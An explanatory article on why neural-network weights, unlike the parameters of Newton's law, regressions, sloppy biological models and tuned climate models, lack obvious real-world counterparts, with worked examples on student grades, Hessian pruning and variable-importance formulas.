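# Why the weights of neural networks have no obvious counterpart in the phenomena they predict

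## What it means for a parameter to stand for something in the world

A scientific model is a simplified description of a real process, which scientists use to predict the process and reason about it. Many models consist of equations containing numbers that are set from measurements. In traditional models, such as Newton's theory of gravitation, each of these numbers stands for something in the world, like the mass of the Earth or the strength of gravity. An artificial neural network is also a set of equations with numbers set from data, and on complicated data it often predicts better than the models scientists build by hand. Most of its numbers are weights, which multiply the signals passing through the network, but no one can readily say what a given weight stands for in the world.

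Scientists now use neural networks to predict protein structures and to track particles at CERN. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 1,600 scientists in which almost 70% feared that machine learning could lead to a reliance on pattern recognition without understanding. The paper also defines what traditional models have and networks lack, and illustrates the definition with two bodies that attract each other.

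### The Earth, the Moon and Newton's law

Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the Earth and the Moon, a variable that changes as the Moon orbits. The masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the gravitational constant $G$ are parameters, numbers that stay fixed while the variables change and that physicists obtain by fitting the theory to measurements. The form of the equation, with the masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance, is a relation. Each of these has a counterpart in the world. The variable $r$ corresponds to the distance between the two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ to their masses, and $G$ to the strength of gravitation. The relation describes how the attraction between the bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them.

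Freiesleben and colleagues define a general condition, elementwise representation, which a model meets if each of its elements represents an element of the phenomenon. Variables represent components of the phenomenon, relations represent dependencies between those components, and parameters represent properties of the dependencies, such as their strength.

Two translations connect a model and a phenomenon. Encoding goes from the phenomenon to the model, as when an astronomer measures the distance to the Moon as 384,400 kilometres and sets $r$ to that value. The equation then gives a force, and dividing the force by the Moon's mass gives an acceleration of about 0.0027 metres per second squared. Decoding goes from the model back to the phenomenon, as when the astronomer concludes that the real Moon accelerates towards the Earth at that rate.

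To use any model for prediction, a scientist must be able to decode its output into a claim about the world. With elementwise representation, the scientist can decode any part of the model. In Newton's law of gravitation, $r$ is the distance between the Earth and the Moon, and it appears squared in the denominator, so doubling the distance would reduce the pull to a quarter. The Earth's mass is a separate number, so one can also ask how a heavier Earth would change the Moon's orbit. Philosophers of science call this surrogative reasoning, which means studying a stand-in to draw conclusions about the thing it stands for.

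An element can meet this condition without having a meaning in isolation, as long as its meaning is fixed once the rest of the model is in place. For example, $G$ would mean something else in an equation that divided by the cube of the distance. The condition is still very strict because it covers every element, and Freiesleben and colleagues call it an extreme case that many scientific models don't fully meet. Models that meet it do so because people built them that way. Modellers pick a few variables based on a theory and restrict the relations to a simple class. When an element turns out to mean nothing, they either find an interpretation for it or remove it.

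Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" more loosely. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), they usually mean internal encodings that support learning and generalisation. A network can have many such representations even if none of its weights represents anything in the way $m_1$ represents a mass.

### A straight line through students' grades

Newton's law describes a cause, whereas a network trained on observations learns only associations. For a fairer comparison, Freiesleben and colleagues use a simpler model, a regression line, to study how skill in language and skill in mathematics are related. Their data, which Cortez and Silva published in 2008, come from students at two public schools in the Alentejo region of Portugal. The data contain each student's grades in Portuguese and in mathematics, both on a scale from 0 to 20, and 30 other variables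 such as age, absences and the parents' education. The mathematics file covers 395 students.

The model supposes that the mathematics grade $Y$ depends on the Portuguese grade $X_p$ along a straight line, plus noise:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_p + \epsilon$$

Fitting the line means choosing $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ so that the mean squared error is as small as possible. For each student one takes the gap between the predicted and the actual grade and squares it, and then one averages the squares over all students. If one also measures the Portuguese grade from its average of 12.55, which statisticians call centring, the result is

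$$\text{predicted mathematics grade} = 10.46 + 0.77 \times (\text{Portuguese grade} - 12.55)$$

The number 10.46 is the expected mathematics grade of a student with an average grade in Portuguese. The number 0.77 is the strength of the association. If two students are one point apart in Portuguese, the one with the higher grade will on average be 0.77 points ahead in mathematics. The line predicts a mathematics grade of about 12.3 for a student with 15 in Portuguese and about 13.1 for a student with 16.

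Both numbers are uncertain, and their margins of uncertainty also describe students. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.91 for the slope and from 10.05 to 10.88 for the average student's grade. If researchers repeatedly drew new samples of students and computed an interval for the slope from each, 95% of those intervals would contain the true slope. Zero lies far outside the slope's interval, so an educator has good reason to believe that the two skills rise together.

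Even these parameters need careful interpretation. Without centring, the constant in the equation becomes 0.80, the expected mathematics grade of a student who scores zero in Portuguese. That counterpart is clear, but very few students in the data scored below 8, so the constant describes students who barely appear in the data. The slope measures an association and does not show that extra Portuguese lessons would raise anyone's mathematics grade. The noise term $\epsilon$ has no specific counterpart because it combines every influence on the mathematics grade other than the Portuguese grade. All of these interpretations assume that a straight line describes the students reasonably well, and regression coefficients can lose their intended meaning when such assumptions fail.

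The line also predicts poorly. On test data, meaning students not used to fit the line, its mean squared error is 16.0, so it typically misses by 4 points on a 20-point scale.

### A neural network for the same students

A neural network consists of simple units. A unit receives several numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, its bias $b$. It then applies a fixed function $f$, the activation function, to the sum:

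$$a = f(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the unit's activation. A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a unit might receive a Portuguese grade with weight 0.5 and a number of absences with weight −1, and have a bias of 1. For a student with a grade of 12 and 6 absences, the sum is 6 − 6 + 1 = 1, so the unit outputs 1. With 8 absences, the sum is −1, so it outputs 0.

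Units stand in layers. The first layer works on the input variables, the second on the activations of the first, and so on until the last layer gives the prediction. In a dense network every unit takes in the whole of the layer before it. One can then write all the weights of a layer as a matrix, with one row for each unit and one column for each incoming number. The network that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on the grades has three layers:

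$$\hat m(x) = W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

The innermost term, $x$, is the list of 31 input variables for one student. $W_1$ and $b_1$ are the weights and biases of the first layer, and each later layer repeats the operation on the previous layer's output. Without the ReLU, the three matrix multiplications would reduce to one, and the network would be equivalent to a linear regression.

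The paper gives all three matrices as 31 by 31, but the last needs only one row because the output is a single grade. That leaves 2,016 parameters, about five for every student in the file. As Bailer-Jones and Bailer-Jones (2002) point out in *Modelling data*, a network consists solely of equations, and the familiar drawing of circles joined by lines is a convenient way to visualise them.

Someone still has to find values for those parameters. For the straight line a formula gives the best values directly. No such formula exists for the network, and trying out all combinations is hopeless with thousands of parameters, so training is a search. It begins with arbitrary weights, usually small random ones. The network predicts grades for the students in the training data, and a loss function, here the mean squared error again, measures how wrong the predictions are. Calculus then gives the gradient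 of the loss, that is, how much the loss would change if one nudged each weight slightly. Each weight $w$ moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The procedure, called gradient descent, then repeats from the new weights, often thousands of times. Bailer-Jones and Bailer-Jones compare it to walking downhill in a landscape whose height is the error. The walk can end in a hollow that is not the lowest point.

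No one ever specifies which input variables matter or what a weight should mean. A weight reaches its final value because moving it there reduced the error, given the values of the other weights at the time.

The trained network has a mean squared error of 8.9 on the test data, a typical miss of about 3 points, compared with 16.0 for the line. This comparison favors the network, which had all the input variables while the line had only one, so Freiesleben and colleagues also fitted a linear regression with several input variables. Its error was 12.4. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came with the extra information about each student, and the other half with the network's more flexible form. These proportions are imprecise because there were fewer than 400 students to divide between training and testing.

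### What a weight lacks

The network predicts more accurately, but its weights don't clearly correspond to anything in the world. Only its inputs, which are facts about students, and its output, which is a grade, still do.

In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) use the weight in row 3 and column 2 of $W_1$ as an example. This weight multiplies the second input variable on its way to the third unit of the first layer. A high value might raise the predicted grade, lower it or make no difference, depending on all the other elements of the model. If the variable is the number of absences, a large positive weight would not show that absent students do better in mathematics, since later layers may subtract whatever this unit passes on, or the unit may output zero for most students. Changing the slope of the regression line from 0.77 to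 0.90 makes a different claim about Portuguese students, which a researcher can check, whereas changing the network's weight by the same amount gives a slightly different function without any particular claim about students.

The relations in the network, like its parameters, have no obvious counterpart in the world. Nobody supposes that skill in mathematics arises in three stages with 31 intermediate quantities in each of the first two. The designers of such a network choose its layers to maximise predictive performance, not to reflect any actual or hypothesised dependency among the students' characteristics. The activation function, in the words of the earlier version, reflects "currently popular heuristics in model training".

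Freiesleben and colleagues argue that neural networks contain elements, such as weights, with no *obvious* counterpart in the phenomenon. The word "obvious" leaves open the possibility that long study of a trained network could reveal a counterpart, though they think this unlikely.

The idea that a network's parameters have no obvious counterpart in the phenomena it predicts is older than the present generation of networks. It has been credited to Bailer-Jones and Bailer-Jones (2002), Bokulich (2011) and Boge (2022). Bailer-Jones and Bailer-Jones, a philosopher and an astronomer, already called the parameters of such models "a means to an end" because networks are "application-neutral". The same kind of network can estimate a star's temperature from its spectrum or sort unrelated data, provided that the data meet a few formal requirements, so the form of its equations cannot come from facts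 about stars.

Either an equation or a neural network can predict how forging a metal changes the size of the microscopic crystal grains inside it. Metallurgists have an equation, motivated by theory, that predicts the grain size from the details of the processing and certain properties of the material, some of which require slow and expensive electron microscopy to measure. A neural network can learn to predict the grain size from the processing details alone, with training data that are cheap to collect. The material properties still influence the grain size, and the training data reflect that influence. But the network has no separate place for each property, as the equation does, where a metallurgist could look it up or put in the value for another alloy.

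### Why size is a different complaint

Whether a network's weights stand for anything in the world is a separate question from whether there are too many to read. The largest networks have billions of weights, more than anyone could read, and people often cite this to explain why neural networks are obscure. But the weights of a small network can also lack obvious counterparts in the world, and a model could have billions of parameters that each stand for something.

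The number of parameters in a neural network does not explain why its weights are hard to interpret. The grades network has only about two thousand parameters, which is very few by current standards, but its weights are no easier to interpret than those of a larger network. Even in a network with one input variable, two ReLU units, one output and seven parameters in total, whether the first weight raises or lowers the prediction depends on the other weights. By contrast, each coefficient in a linear regression with ten thousand input variables would still represent the contribution of one variable after adjustment for the rest. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a more realistic example, the numerical simulators that scientists build from known mechanisms. These can be so complex that fitting them to data by standard statistical methods is intractable, but their parameters may still stand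 for real quantities.

Programs that discover equations automatically search for short formulas that fit a set of data, and their developers tend to call the results interpretable because they are short. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, object that this confuses sparsity, the property of having few terms, with an understanding of the mechanism that produced the data. A formula with three terms may fit well while nobody knows what the terms stand for. One group in their review dealt with this by letting its program choose only among terms whose physical meaning was already known. The terms in the resulting formula then have physical counterparts, but only because the researchers supplied them at the start. Rowan and Doostan doubt that a discovery can be interpretable in their sense without prior knowledge.

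The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that scientists struggle to understand a phenomenon through a deep network chiefly because they lack scientific and empirical evidence linking the model to the phenomenon, rather than because the network is complex or a black box. If Sullivan is right, this limits what the thesis about weights can prove, because a network with such evidence behind it could teach scientists something even though none of its weights stands for anything. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that this is possible, since on their account a network as a whole can represent aspects of a phenomenon. They claim only that scientists cannot use the traditional method of learning a fact about the world by reading off a parameter.

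Freiesleben and colleagues describe a continuum of models, with Newton's law of gravitation at one end and deep neural networks, in which almost no element represents anything, at the other. Statistical models with terms for the joint effect of several variables lie somewhere between. A model's position depends on the share of its elements that have a counterpart in the world, regardless of how many elements it has. Some respected theories are not at the Newtonian end. The earlier version of the paper lists the wave function of quantum physics among the elements that are difficult or impossible to interpret.

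## How well the parameters of traditional models meet this standard

The parameters of traditional models often don't represent what their makers intended. A regression coefficient can have the wrong sign, a model of a living cell can predict well while its reaction rates remain almost unknown, and climate modellers adjust some parameters until the overall result looks right. The contrast with neural networks is therefore less sharp than the example of Newton's law suggests.

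### Regression coefficients

Suppose that a student's score $y$ on a mathematics test, counted from some baseline, follows the equation

$$y = 3x_1 - 2x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the weekly hours of tutoring and $x_2$ is the number of topics the student has not understood. Among students with the same number of such topics, each extra hour of tutoring adds 3 points. But students who struggle get more tutoring, and in this invented school $x_2$ is on average $2x_1$. A researcher who has recorded only the tutoring hours will find that the average score at $x_1$ hours is $3x_1 - 2(2x_1) = -x_1$. The fitted slope is −1, and anyone who reads it as the effect of tutoring will conclude that tutoring does harm.

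Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the true coefficients are $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and $x_2$ rises on average by $\delta$ for each unit of $x_1$, a regression on $x_1$ alone gives

$$\text{slope} = \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\delta$$

The bias disappears only if the omitted variable has no effect or is unrelated to the included one. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove it, since data on a million students would only make the estimate of −1 more precise.

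The slope of −1 does have a counterpart, because students with one more hour of tutoring do score a point lower on average. Someone who knows only the hours should predict that difference. The mistake is to read this association as an effect of tutoring. Freiesleben and colleagues explain the difference using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". Associations are on the lowest rung. Questions about interventions, such as whether providing tutoring would raise grades, are on the next. The top rung holds questions such as whether a particular student would have done better with tutoring at a younger age. To answer questions above the lowest rung, researchers need experiments or assumptions about causes that the data cannot test. In the invented school, they would have to record $x_2$ as well and assume that nothing else influences both tutoring and scores.

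Recording $x_2$ can cause a different problem, collinearity, which arises when input variables move together. If $x_2$ were exactly $2x_1$ for every student, the coefficients 3 and −2 would give the same predictions as −1 and 0, or as 101 and −51. The predictions would depend only on the first coefficient plus twice the second, so no amount of such data could determine the two separately. Real variables are seldom perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation still makes the estimates much less precise. At a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each estimated coefficient is $1/(1-0.99^2)$, or about 50, times what it would be with uncorrelated variables, so its confidence interval is about seven times as wide. This hardly affects predictions as long as new students follow the old pattern. But if a student has one hour of tutoring and no misunderstood topics, which breaks the pattern, the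 three pairs of coefficients give predictions of 3, −1 and 101.

### Sloppy models

Something similar happens in models that are not linear. Take a mixture of two radioactive substances, one gram of each, that decay at rates $k_1$ and $k_2$. The amount left after time $t$ is

$$e^{-k_1 t} + e^{-k_2 t}$$

If both rates are 1, changing them to 0.9 and 1.1 moves the curve by at most about 0.3% of the starting amount, while raising both to 1.1 moves it by up to 3.5%. From measurements of the total with a 1% error, one could therefore learn a good deal about the average of the two rates but very little about the gap between them.

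Researchers call a combination of parameters stiff if changing it strongly affects the model's behaviour, like the average here, and sloppy if changing it has little effect, like the gap. In a sloppy model, the sensitivities to different combinations are spread roughly evenly over many orders of magnitude, so some large joint changes to the parameters leave the predictions almost unchanged.

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes such as circadian rhythm, metabolism and signalling in cells. Each is a set of differential equations with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. Starting from the published values, they calculated the average squared change $\chi^2$ in the predicted amounts of all the molecules over time as the parameters varied. For small changes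 this is approximately

$$\chi^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_1 u_1^2 + \lambda_2 u_2^2 + \dots\right)$$

Each $u_i$ is a movement along one combination of the parameters, measured on a logarithmic scale, and $\lambda_i$ is the sensitivity to that combination. In all but one of the models, the largest $\lambda$ was more than a million times the smallest. The distance the parameters can move before the behaviour changes by a given amount is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so in those models they could move over a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. Most directions also mixed many parameters, so a modeller could not sort the individual parameters into important and unimportant ones.

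The group then asked how well ideal data would determine the parameters. They assumed 100 data points per parameter, each with a 10% error, from a system the model could fit perfectly. In most of the models, many parameters were still uncertain by more than 100%.

One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to two growth factors. An earlier team had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments, which left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. The fitted model still gave a tight prediction of how active the protein ERK would be after a dose of growth factor when one branch of the signalling network was blocked. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that experimenters would have to measure all 24 parameters involved to within about 25% to get an equally tight prediction from direct measurements. If they measured 23 that precisely but could only narrow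 the last to a thousandfold range, the prediction would probably be useless. Gutenkunst and colleagues advise modellers to judge their models by the predictions, not the parameter values.

These parameters do have counterparts in the cell, although that advice sounds close to how engineers treat a neural network. Each is a property of a named reaction, such as the rate at which one protein activates another. Gutenkunst and colleagues insist that dividing the system into reactions is not an artefact of modelling, because experiments and evolution both act on individual reactions. The data do not supply the parameters' values, however. They also concede the more serious possibility that one pathway in a successful model stands in for two parallel pathways in the real cell, in which case its parameters would describe neither.

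Hagen, White and Tidor later disputed how hard it is to find the values. In *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design* (2013), they took the same 48-parameter model and treated the published version as the real cell. A computer searched 150,475 possible experiments, which varied the doses of growth factor and raised or lowered the amounts of up to three proteins a hundredfold. At each step it picked the experiment that would reduce the uncertainty most, simulated the noisy results and fitted the model again. After six experiments beyond the first, the calculated uncertainty was below 10% for all 48 parameters, and no estimate was off by more than 30%. Gutenkunst and colleagues had partly allowed for this by noting that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model. But the simulated conditions were favorable, since each experiment measured all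 32 kinds of molecule at 100 points in time and the model being fitted had exactly the right equations.

No real cell obeys a model's equations exactly. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, tested what happens when the equations are slightly wrong. They replaced a standard simplification of the enzyme reactions with the fuller mechanism behind it, which raised the number of parameters from 48 to 70, and used this larger model to simulate the cell. Then they fitted the 48-parameter model to simulated data from five experiments that another group had selected to pin down its parameters. With an adequate model the squared error would have been about 7,000, but it never fell below 96,000. The 48-parameter model had lost its power to predict because the selected experiments depended on details it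 left out, yet its parameters still appeared to be known to within about 40%.

Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, accept that sloppiness helps prediction but argue that it weakens explanation. If a model's output hardly depends on most of its parameters, a good fit is weak evidence that the mechanisms those parameters describe operate in the cell. The researchers propose comparing models at different levels of detail. In a detailed model of the cell cycle in frog embryos, with 13 free parameters, changes to the internal reaction rates can compensate for changes in how fast the cell makes and destroys the protein cyclin B. A reduced model with three free parameters replaces part of the network with a measured response curve. It reproduces similar oscillations and constrains the two cyclin rates much more tightly, but explaining where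 the response curve comes from requires the detailed model.

### Tuned parameters in climate models

Even a parameter with a clear meaning can have a value that compensates for an error elsewhere in the model. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells far larger than a cloud, so they represent clouds with simplified formulas. Modellers tune the parameters in these formulas until the simulated climate resembles the observed one. *Tuning the climate of a global model* (Mauritsen et al., 2012) reports that some of the tuned parameters are not observable.

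One tuned parameter is the threshold radius, the average size that droplets in a cloud must exceed before the model turns cloud water into rain. A larger threshold delays rain and leaves more cloud. It also alters how strongly particles of pollution cool the planet by making clouds brighter and longer-lived. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013), in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, built two alternative versions of CM3, a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, with different but plausible cloud parameters. The three versions simulate a nearly identical present-day climate, but their histories differ:

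| Threshold radius (micrometres) | Simulated warming over the 20th century (°C) |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.57 |
| 8.2 (standard CM3) | 0.22 |
| 10.6 | about 0 |

The observed warming was between 0.53 and 0.59 °C, which seems to favour a threshold of 6.0 micrometres. Satellite records of droplet size in clouds that have and have not begun to rain provide another check on the threshold. Suzuki and Jing (2017), in *Process-oriented evaluation of warm rain process in global models with satellite observations*, report that the version with 10.6 micrometres matches those records best, although it produces almost no warming. Suzuki, Golaz and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating cloud parameterizations in a climate model with satellite observations*, conclude that the model contains errors that compensate for each other. The value of 6.0 gives the right warming at least partly because it offsets another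 error.

Climate modellers have begun to look for such errors automatically. Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, define structural error as a mismatch with observations that no choice of parameter values can remove. Modellers often widen the margin of acceptable mismatch, but in the paper's experiments this pushed the parameters towards values that compensated for the error. The paper's method detects the observations that the model cannot match and drops them from the fit. Applied to 34 parameters of an atmosphere model, it found settings that came closer to observations than the default on several measures. The method cannot repair the equations, but developers can use it to identify which simulated quantities the model gets wrong whatever the parameter values.

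### Between Newton's law and a neural network

All the parameters discussed so far had a meaning assigned in advance. The continuum that Freiesleben and colleagues describe also includes established models with elements that are hard to interpret at all.

One example is the generalized additive model, which replaces the straight lines of a regression with curves:

$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + \epsilon$$

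The curve $f_1$ could show how the expected test score varies with hours of tutoring when the other variables stay fixed. Software commonly builds such a curve by adding up overlapping humps, each multiplied by a fitted coefficient. A single coefficient means little, because neighbouring humps contribute to the same stretch of the curve, and a different set of humps could produce practically the same curve with other coefficients. The model as a whole is still easy to read because each curve belongs to one input variable, whereas a dense neural network has no such separate curves.

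The wave function of quantum mechanics is a harder case. For a single particle, the square of its magnitude at a place gives the probability density of finding the particle there. But multiplying the function by −1 changes no prediction, and for two particles it depends on six coordinates instead of the three of ordinary space. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether it describes a physical thing or only what an observer should expect, though the predictions of quantum mechanics are among the most accurate in science.

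For most traditional parameters, unlike the weights of a network, someone can say what it would mean for the value to be wrong. The satellite records are evidence against a threshold of 6.0 micrometres because the threshold is a claim about droplets. A biologist who doubts a reaction rate can try to measure it, and a statistician who suspects an omitted variable can collect it and fit the regression again. This advantage matters little if nobody checks the values. According to Gelens and colleagues, thousands of parameters may be uncertain in simulations of whole cells, and modellers take many estimates from related organisms or other experimental conditions.

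A weight in the student-grades network can't be checked this way, because it doesn't describe anything about students. Further training may change the weight and reduce the error in the network's predictions, but the earlier value was not a false description of students.

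## Why the effect of one weight depends on the others

A weight in the student-grades network describes nothing about students, but changing it changes the predicted grades. In a dense network like this one, the effect of that change depends on the student and on almost every other weight. Unlike a regression coefficient, the weight therefore has no fixed role in the model that a researcher could try to match to something in the world.

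Take a regression with two input variables:

$$\hat y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$$

The sensitivity of the prediction to a parameter is the rate at which the prediction changes when one changes that parameter and leaves the rest alone. For $\beta_1$ it is simply the input:

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \beta_1} = x_1$$

If $x_1$ is the centred Portuguese grade, raising its coefficient $\beta_1$ from 0.77 to 0.87 adds 0.3 points to the predicted mathematics grade of any student 3 points above average in Portuguese, whatever the other coefficients are. As the tutoring example showed, other input variables do influence which value of $\beta_1$ fits the data best, but they don't alter how a given change in $\beta_1$ affects the prediction.

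### Adding up the paths

Let $w_{ji}$ be the weight that unit $j$ of the first layer applies to input variable $x_i$. Raising this weight by a small amount $\delta$ raises the sum inside the unit, $z_j$, by $\delta x_i$, and raises the unit's activation by $\delta x_i$ times the slope of the activation function, $f'(z_j)$. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. The change in activation then passes through every unit of the second layer to the output. Each path multiplies the change by every weight and slope along it, and the contributions of all the paths add up at the output.

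This is the chain rule of calculus. For the grades network it gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial w_{ji}} = x_i\, f'(z_j) \sum_{k=1}^{31} u_{kj}\, f'(s_k)\, v_k$$

where $u_{kj}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$ of the second layer, $s_k$ is the sum inside unit $k$, and $v_k$ is the weight from unit $k$ to the output. There are 31 paths because the second layer has 31 units. Each further layer of that size would multiply the number by 31, so a network with ten such layers before the output would have about 26 trillion paths from each first-layer unit. Training software never lists them. It works backwards from the output one layer at a time and reuses the sums it has already computed, a procedure called backpropagation.

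The formula contains 62 later weights explicitly. The rest affect the result through the slopes, because whether a second-layer unit is on or off depends on everything that feeds into it. Of the 2,016 parameters in the grades network, only the final bias does not affect the sensitivity to a first-layer weight.

A much smaller network is enough to show the consequences. It has ReLU units, all its biases are zero, and it receives the inputs 2 and 1. The first unit multiplies them by the weights 1 and −1, so its sum is 2 − 1 = 1 and its activation is 1. It feeds two further units through weights of 3 and 1, which gives them activations of 3 and 1. Their output weights are 1 and $w$, so the output is $3 + w$. There are two paths from the first unit to the output, with products $3 \times 1$ and $1 \times w$, and all the slopes are 1. The sensitivity to the first weight is therefore

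$$2(3 + w)$$

| $w$ | Output | Output if the first weight rises from 1 to 1.1 | Sensitivity to the first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | −1 | −1.2 | −2 |

The first weight has the same value and receives the same input in all three rows, but increasing it raises the output in one row, has no effect in another and lowers the output in the remaining one. A weight two layers away determines which effect it has. Freiesleben and colleagues attribute the same positive, neutral and negative effects to a single weight in the grades network.

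If the second input rises from 1 to 3, the sum inside the first unit becomes 2 − 3 = −1. The unit switches off, and the sensitivity to the first weight is 0 for every value of $w$, even though the first weight, the input it multiplies and all the later weights are unchanged. A weight may therefore matter a great deal for one student and not at all for another who differs only in another input.

Without the ReLUs, the network reduces to a linear regression, in which a variable's coefficient is found by multiplying the weights along each path from that variable to the output and adding the products. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* takes each variable's contribution directly from these coefficients when the activation functions are linear. Even then, each coefficient is an entry in the product of the weight matrices, and no single weight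 has a meaning apart from the weights it is multiplied by.

### Removing two weights at once

Researchers often measure the importance of a weight by ablation, which means setting it to zero and observing what changes. Because the effect of one weight depends on the others, ablating two together can have a very different effect from the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

In the small network with $w = -2$, the output is 1. Ablating the first weight switches the first unit off and lowers the output to 0, a change of −1. Ablating the weight of 3 instead lowers the output to −2, a change of −3. Ablating both changes the output by −1, rather than by the sum of −4, because the weight of 3 has no effect once the first unit is off.

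Weights on parallel paths can also interact through the error. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the network produces it. Ablating the weight of 3 gives an output of −2 and a squared error of 9. Ablating the weight of 1 on the other path gives an output of 3 and a squared error of 4. Ablating both gives an output of 0 and a squared error of only 1, because the two paths' contributions to the output had opposite signs.

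The general formula for such effects comes from approximating the loss near the trained weights. At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so the first-order terms vanish, and the change in the loss $L$ is roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$, and the $H_{ij}$ are second derivatives of the loss, which form a square table called the Hessian. Its diagonal entries describe what happens when one weight changes alone, and its off-diagonal entries, the cross-terms, describe how the effect of one weight changes with another. In the example, the diagonal terms contribute 9 and 4 and the cross-term contributes −12, giving the total of 1 just found.

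Engineers first needed the cross-terms for pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller. An early method called Optimal Brain Damage kept only the diagonal of the Hessian and so treated each weight as if it acted alone. Babak Hassibi and David Stork replaced it in the early 1990s with Optimal Brain Surgeon, which uses the whole Hessian. It estimates the cost of removing weight $q$ as

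$$\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian, and it adjusts all the remaining weights to make up for the loss. In the small network, the diagonal alone puts the cost of removing the weight of 1 at 4. But if one removes it and lowers the weight of 3 to 1, the network gives the same output as before for every input, so the true cost is zero. A method that ignored the cross-terms would have kept a weight that the network could do without.

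The full Hessian quickly becomes too large to work with as networks grow. It covers about two million pairs of weights for the grades network and about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ for a model with seven billion parameters. Even the full Hessian would describe only interactions between two weights at a time, and only for small changes near the trained weights.

### Reading importance from the weights

Long before language models, scientists in applied fields wanted to know which input variables a network relied on, and many tried to read the answer from its weights. Two formulas became standard for networks with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between the inputs and the output. Both combine the weights along each path. Let $w_{ji}$ again be the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and let $v_j$ be the weight from that unit to the output. David Garson's formula of 1991 gives each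 input a share of every hidden unit and adds up the shares:

$$G_i = \sum_j \frac{|w_{ji}\,v_j|}{\sum_k |w_{jk}\,v_j|}$$

The ecologist Julian Olden's formula adds up the products with their signs:

$$O_i = \sum_j w_{ji}\,v_j$$

*Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) applies Garson's formula to a network that predicts radon levels in an underground laboratory in Spain. In the version it prints, the size of the output weight, $|v_j|$, appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* carries out the cancellation and gives a formula with no output weights. A hidden unit that contributes almost nothing to the output then counts as much as the most influential one. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and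 glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of plant waste processing, uses a different version that keeps the output weight as a multiplier. Two studies that report "Garson's" importance may therefore have calculated different quantities.

Olden's formula is the sum over paths with every slope set to 1. It is exact for a linear network but can fail badly for others. Let $x$ be the difference between a patient's temperature and the normal one. Fever and hypothermia are both dangerous, so suppose a network predicts risk as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals the size of the difference. The prediction depends only on temperature, but Olden's formula gives temperature an importance of $1 - 1 = 0$, because the two paths cancel in the sum even though they are never active at the same time.

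Garson's formula has the opposite weakness, since it adds absolute values and so never lets effects cancel. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, point out that an input should count as less important if it raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, but the formula adds the two effects together. The output of a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ does not depend on $x_1$, but Garson's formula assigns $x_1$ two thirds of the importance.

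*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) compared the formulas on simulated data, for which the true importance of each variable was known. Earlier comparisons had used real ecological data, for which nobody knew the right answer. Rankings from Olden's formula had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's formula, then the most common in ecology, came last.

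That result did not hold up as a general ranking. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, criticised the design of such comparisons and ran a new simulation in which Garson's formula did better than Olden's in every sample. The contradiction is not surprising, because the way the formulas work should favour Olden's when relationships are nearly linear and Garson's when a variable's effect changes direction. A scientist with real data usually turns to a neural network because the shape of the relationship is unknown, and so may not know which formula suits the data.

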